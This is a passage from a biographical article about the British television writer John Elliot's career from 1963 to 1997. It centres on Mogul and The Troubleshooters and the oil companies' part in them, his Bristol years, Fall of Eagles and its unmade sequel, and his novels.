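Both remakes adapt the first story. Vittorio Cottafavi directed the Italian *A come Andromeda* from Inisero Cremaschi's adaptation, which kept the British setting but used Italian locations. The BBC's 2006 version, with Tom Hardy as Fleming, has a different ending. Vineyard points out that this ending leaves no room for the sequel.

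## Mogul, The Troubleshooters and the later career, 1963–1997

In 1963–64, after the second Andromeda serial, Elliot produced *First Night*, a BBC series of single plays. He wrote two of them, *The Youngest Profession* (1963) and *Hunt the Man* (1964). The series also included *The Road*, a ghost story by Nigel Kneale, the creator of Quatermass.

Elliot probably left the BBC staff during 1964, while the BBC was still showing plays from the *First Night* series, although some accounts date his resignation to 1963. His own list of posts, published by the British Entertainment History Project, shows him as freelance only from 1964, and he counts *Hunt the Man*, a *First Night* play, as freelance work. The 1963 date may be connected with his next project, *Mogul*. He began work on it more than eighteen months before its first broadcast in July 1965, so he had started by the first days of 1964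 at the latest, while he was still producing *First Night*.

### Oil and the oil companies

Elliot told the story of the new series in a book, *Mogul: The Making of a Myth* (1970). He wanted to write a drama series about big business, a subject he had tried in a single programme, *The Golden Egg*. He chose the oil industry, and knew a little about how it presented itself because Anglo-Iranian had been one of the sponsors at Greenpark.

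He did his research among the public relations departments of the major oil companies. He was again using the method of the dramatised documentary, but the oil companies, unlike a magistrates' court, had staff whose job was to manage what a visiting writer thought of them.

The oil companies were wary of the project and uneasy about the name Mogul, perhaps because it suggests a greedy tycoon or sounds rather like Mobil. Shell and BP agreed to help after Elliot and the BBC changed the opening story, and in return the episodes carried a credit acknowledging the help of the British oil industry.

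So two of the largest oil companies influenced a script about their own industry before the public saw it. They kept some power afterwards because they could stop helping, and a drama about rigs, refineries and tankers would have been hard to make without them. Elliot had worked under patrons before, at Greenpark and probably on *War in the Air*, so he may have found the arrangement less strange than a playwright would. His account of it also needs some caution, because when the book came out he had been back on the BBC's staff for three years and was still writing for a series that depended on the companies' goodwill.

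The series covered subjects that an oil company's publicity department would have been unlikely to choose. According to Streamline's programme guide *The Troubleshooters*, the plots of the first series included industrial espionage, fraud inside the company and negligence that nearly caused an accident on a North Sea rig. Later episodes dealt with redundant workers who occupied a Mogul depot, a Welsh town facing a new refinery, Māori landowners who opposed oil development in New Zealand, and the oil embargo against Rhodesia.

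If the drama favoured the industry, it did so mainly through its point of view. The regular characters all worked for Mogul, and each week they had to solve a problem for the company. A protester could win the argument in one episode but would not return the following week, as the oilmen did. Elliot could have written the series this way without any pressure from Shell or BP, because he had set out to write about a company from the inside.

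Television Heaven's review *Mogul and The Troubleshooters* (2024) reports that people in the oil industry praised the series' attention to detail and that some used it informally for training. It adds that Elliot "is said to have modelled" Mogul on BP. The review gives no source for these claims, but the industry was certainly friendly. The Oil Industries Club invited Geoffrey Keen, who played one of the executives, to a dinner and greeted him as a fellow oilman. This friendliness is good evidence that Elliot got the details right, but weaker evidence that he asked the industry hard questions, and it may even suggest slightly that he did not.

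### The first episode

The BBC showed the opening episode, "Kelly's Eye" (the bingo caller's phrase for number one), on 7 July 1965. Elliot almost certainly wrote it, since he had devised the series and revised its opening story for the oil companies.

Mogul strikes oil in the North Sea and swears everyone involved to secrecy, but the news reaches the press. Brian Stead (Keen), the director of operations, wants whoever leaked it sacked, and Peter Thornton (Ray Barrett), who manages the North Sea operations, has to deal with it.

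The secrecy makes commercial sense. Rivals who know about a strike can bid for neighbouring areas, and anyone who hears before the news is public can make money from the shares. Elliot therefore had a kind of crime story, with suspects and an investigator, in which the thing stolen was information. Stead and Thornton could also reasonably disagree. Stead, in his London office, has to protect the company's interests. Thornton presumably has to go on working with the people under suspicion, and a manager who hunts down one of his own men may lose the trust of the others.

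The opening story was a shrewd choice because it is less about oil than about what the company can demand of its employees, which viewers could follow without knowing anything about drilling. It was also relevant to the people Elliot had been interviewing, because the public relations department has to take the calls when a secret gets into the newspapers.

The strike was slightly ahead of real events. No company had yet found oil under the British part of the North Sea, and BP's first discovery there, in September 1965, was gas.

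### From *Mogul* to *The Troubleshooters*

Much of the press liked the first episode. The *Daily Sketch* called it "a rattling good start", the *Daily Mirror* predicted stardom for Barrett, and Tom Gregg of *The Guardian* thought the BBC might have "a gusher on her hands". But in September *The Observer* pointed out that the BBC was keeping the series while dropping one with twice as many viewers.

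The thirteen episodes of the first series were largely self-contained plays, linked by several executives. They moved between the boardroom, the Middle East, a strike in a Tyneside shipyard and other parts of the business. This suited Elliot, who wanted to show a whole company, but it gave viewers few reasons to come back for any particular character.

Elliot's book records that the BBC agreed to a second series on condition that it was more popular and had a new title. He proposed *The Troubleshooters* himself. The new version had fewer regular characters. Stead and the company secretary, Willy Izard (Philip Latham), stayed, but two other executives, Robert Driscoll and Derek Prentice, went. Thornton now led alternate episodes with a new character, Alec Stewart (Robert Hardy), an ambitious rival. Having two leads must have helped with the workload, as the BBC had doubled the order to 26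 episodes for 1966.

The change of title moved attention from the company to the men it sent out. The stories turned increasingly on the rivalry between Thornton and Stewart, and some plots ran for months or years, among them the end of Thornton's marriage and a long fight with another oil company, Zenith. In 1967 Stead and Stewart fought for a seat on the board, and the loser would have to leave. In other stories, Algeria imprisoned Stewart as a spy, and mercenaries captured Izard, the company secretary, in an African civil war. Elliot's first idea had been more sober, but the rebuilt series kept his subject on the air until January 1972. In the last episode, Stead is about to retire when the company offers him the chairmanship.

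The BBC put the typical audience for *The Troubleshooters* at 7.5 million in the first three months of 1967, 8.75 million in the same months of 1968 and 7.75 million in August 1970. *A for Andromeda* had drawn more viewers, but only for seven weeks.

### Elliot's share

Elliot wrote 29 of the 136 episodes. He wrote fewer after the first series, when a team took over most of the scripts. The team included John Lucarotti, James Mitchell, Ian Kennedy Martin and Anthony Read, who had been story editor and became producer in 1969. Elliot commented on the other writers' scripts, and in his list he claims credit for the format (the written plan of the setting, characters and kinds of story) of each new run up to 1971. He seems to have revised it each year.

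In 1961 Elliot had credited Hoyle with only the concept of *A for Andromeda*. By that standard, much of *The Troubleshooters* belongs to the people who wrote the 107 episodes that Elliot didn't. Like Hoyle, he supplied the idea, but he did far more than Hoyle to develop it. He invented the company and its people, wrote a fifth of the scripts and read the rest, though nobody can measure how much his comments changed them.

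The awards were similarly divided. Elliot lists the 1966 producers' guild award as a win for the series, but the guild gave it to Peter Graham Scott, the producer from 1965 to 1968, for his work on a dramatic series. In 1971 the Society of Film and Television Arts, now BAFTA, gave Elliot its Shell International Award for the series. The society chose the winner, but the award's name is still a little awkward because Elliot had altered a script to get Shell's help.

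Elliot and Read both enjoyed it when real events matched their plots. BP announced an oil strike in Alaska three days before an episode in which Mogul struck oil there, and Read told a newspaper that the programme had been "in the can" since the previous November. Elliot mentioned an episode about a fatal attempt on the water-speed record, shown shortly before Donald Campbell died making one, and another that anticipated the secession of Biafra from Nigeria. The series made up to 26 stories a year about accidents, wars and oil wells, so some were bound to match the news. Good research helped. Other companies had already found oil in Alaska in 1968, so a strike by Mogul was a sensible guess. But it can only have been luck that a real earthquake happened on the night the cast recorded an episode about one.

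The BBC wiped most of the tapes, and 48 episodes are known to survive. They include "Kelly's Eye", five others from the first series and the whole last series. The final two series were in colour, but only one episode, "Camelot on a Clear Day", survives in colour. The original of another episode, "You're Not Going to Believe This, But...", is lost, but a remake with different actors survives. The BBC used the remake to try out a camera that recorded film and video together. Alan Lawson may have meant this trial when he asked Elliot about the "Electroni-Cam" in 1993. Elliot could not remember it and suggested that Scott might.

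### *Rainbow City* and Bristol

Elliot's last large job as a freelance in the 1960s was *Rainbow City* (1967), the series about a Jamaican solicitor, which he devised, produced and directed. Errol John, who had appeared in *A Man from the Sun* eleven years earlier, played the lead. In his list, Elliot counts five plays and says he wrote four of them. He shared the writing with Horace James, so either the two men wrote some episodes together or James wrote only a small part of the series. Either way, Elliot kept most of the control over a series about Black life in Britain, and his later remark that Black writers should be doing such work seems partly a comment on *Rainbow City*.

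He then rejoined the BBC's staff as Head of Programmes for its South and West region, based in Bristol. In an interview published by Connected Histories of the BBC, a former producer recalled that in the days of regional radio, the equivalent Head of Programmes decided when the West of England would leave the national network to broadcast its own material. The producer guessed that this came to thirty hours a week. Elliot's job was presumably similar, with television added. He continued to write for *The Troubleshooters* while in the post.

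The British Entertainment History Project's summary of his interview describes him as Head of Programmes until 1970, but his list also includes a more senior post for that year, "Controller, BBC South & West". If he held that post, it was only briefly, because he left the staff for good in 1970. The BBC was breaking up its large English regions at the time, which may explain both the promotion and the departure.

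He continued to work in Bristol as a freelance for another eighteen years, often on what he called "narrative drama". He said in his interview that his film *The Fox* (1973) launched this kind of programme there, but in his later letter to Lawson he credited *Country Tales* instead, a set of half-hour films that included his own *The Postmistress*. He also wrote for Bristol's well-known natural history programmes, including *Some of My Best Friends Are Vultures* and a drama-documentary about man-eating tigers in India. For the BBC in London, he adapted Chekhov's *Platonov* (1971) for Rex Harrison and created *The Double Dealers* (1974) with Stephen Barlay.

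### *Fall of Eagles* and the sequel that nobody made

*Fall of Eagles* (1974) was Elliot's most ambitious project of the 1970s. Its thirteen episodes show the collapse of the ruling families of Austria, Germany and Russia, covering events from 1848 to 1918, according to Likelist's *John Elliot (Writer)*. Elliot devised the format and wrote episodes with Elizabeth Holford, and Stuart Burge produced. Elliot also wrote a book of the series. He remembered that the series was little noticed in Britain but headed the BBC's list of drama exports for a long time.

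Elliot left one story about it out of the recorded interview but told Lawson in a letter. He had written a further script, about the Kerensky government that ruled Russia between the two revolutions of 1917. It was to open a second series, *The Defence of Democracy*, a dramatised history of the Comintern, the organisation through which Moscow directed foreign communist parties. The series would have followed the death of liberal democracy in Europe from 1917 to 1939, including Béla Kun in Hungary, the General Strike in Britain, and the fighting between fascists and communists in Germany and Italy. The BBC liked the script and bought it, but never made the series. Elliot was "convinced it was suppressed in a deliberate act of political censorship", but added that "of course I can't prove it".

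The idea is not absurd, because the subject was sensitive in a decade of bitter strikes, and the BBC had a commercial reason to continue if *Fall of Eagles* sold abroad as well as he remembered. However, broadcasters often buy scripts they do not produce. Few people in Britain had noticed the first series, and another period drama set across much of Europe would have been expensive. Elliot did not name anyone who had given an order. The BBC was also willing to broadcast drama about the General Strike. In 1975 it showed *Days of Hope*, Ken Loach's openly left-wing serial, which ends with the strike. The row over that serial could have made the BBC more nervous about Elliot's, but this is a guess.

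His memory of the series was not perfect, either. He told Lawson that it ended with Lenin's return to Russia in a sealed train, in an episode that Trevor Griffiths had "splendidly scripted". Lenin returned in April 1917, but the series continues into 1918, and Griffiths's episode, *Absolute Beginners*, is about the 1903 split in Lenin's party. A writer is more likely to remember a cancelled series than the order of someone else's episodes, so his account is still good evidence that he wrote the Kerensky script and that the BBC dropped the project, though he had only a suspicion about the BBC's motive.

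### *According to Hoyle* and the novels

Elliot returned to his old collaborator in *According to Hoyle*, which was very probably a documentary about him. Elliot's list describes it as a "BBC TV feature", a term the BBC usually used for a factual programme, while filmographies list it as a television film. The title alone doesn't show that it was about Fred Hoyle, since "according to Hoyle" is an old phrase for playing by the rules, after an eighteenth-century writer on card games. But Hoyle kept a copy, and the St John's College, Cambridge, catalogue *Papers of Sir Fred Hoyle (1915-2001), astronomer* includes a can of 16mm colour film with that title.

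Elliot dated *According to Hoyle* to 1976, while the filmographies give 1977. His dates tend to be early. He put *The Murder Machine* in 1978 and *Hijack to Mogadishu* in 1979, though the BBC showed both in 1980. He was probably recording when he did the work, so he would have made *According to Hoyle* in 1976 for broadcast on BBC2 the next year.

He also published three novels without Hoyle, all with Souvenir Press: *Long River* (1967), *Duel* (1969) and *Blood Upon the Snow* (1977). Hachette UK credits him with five books besides the two Andromeda novels, which is right if it includes those on *Mogul* and *Fall of Eagles*. His own list leaves out *Duel*, so it is incomplete even for books. It includes *The Hofstede*, a novel he worked on between 1982 and 1992 but never published.

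His last television drama was *A Chance to Dance*, written with Julia Elliot. HTV, the ITV company for Wales and the west of England, recorded it in 1988, and it aired in 1993. He died in Bristol on 14 August 1997.
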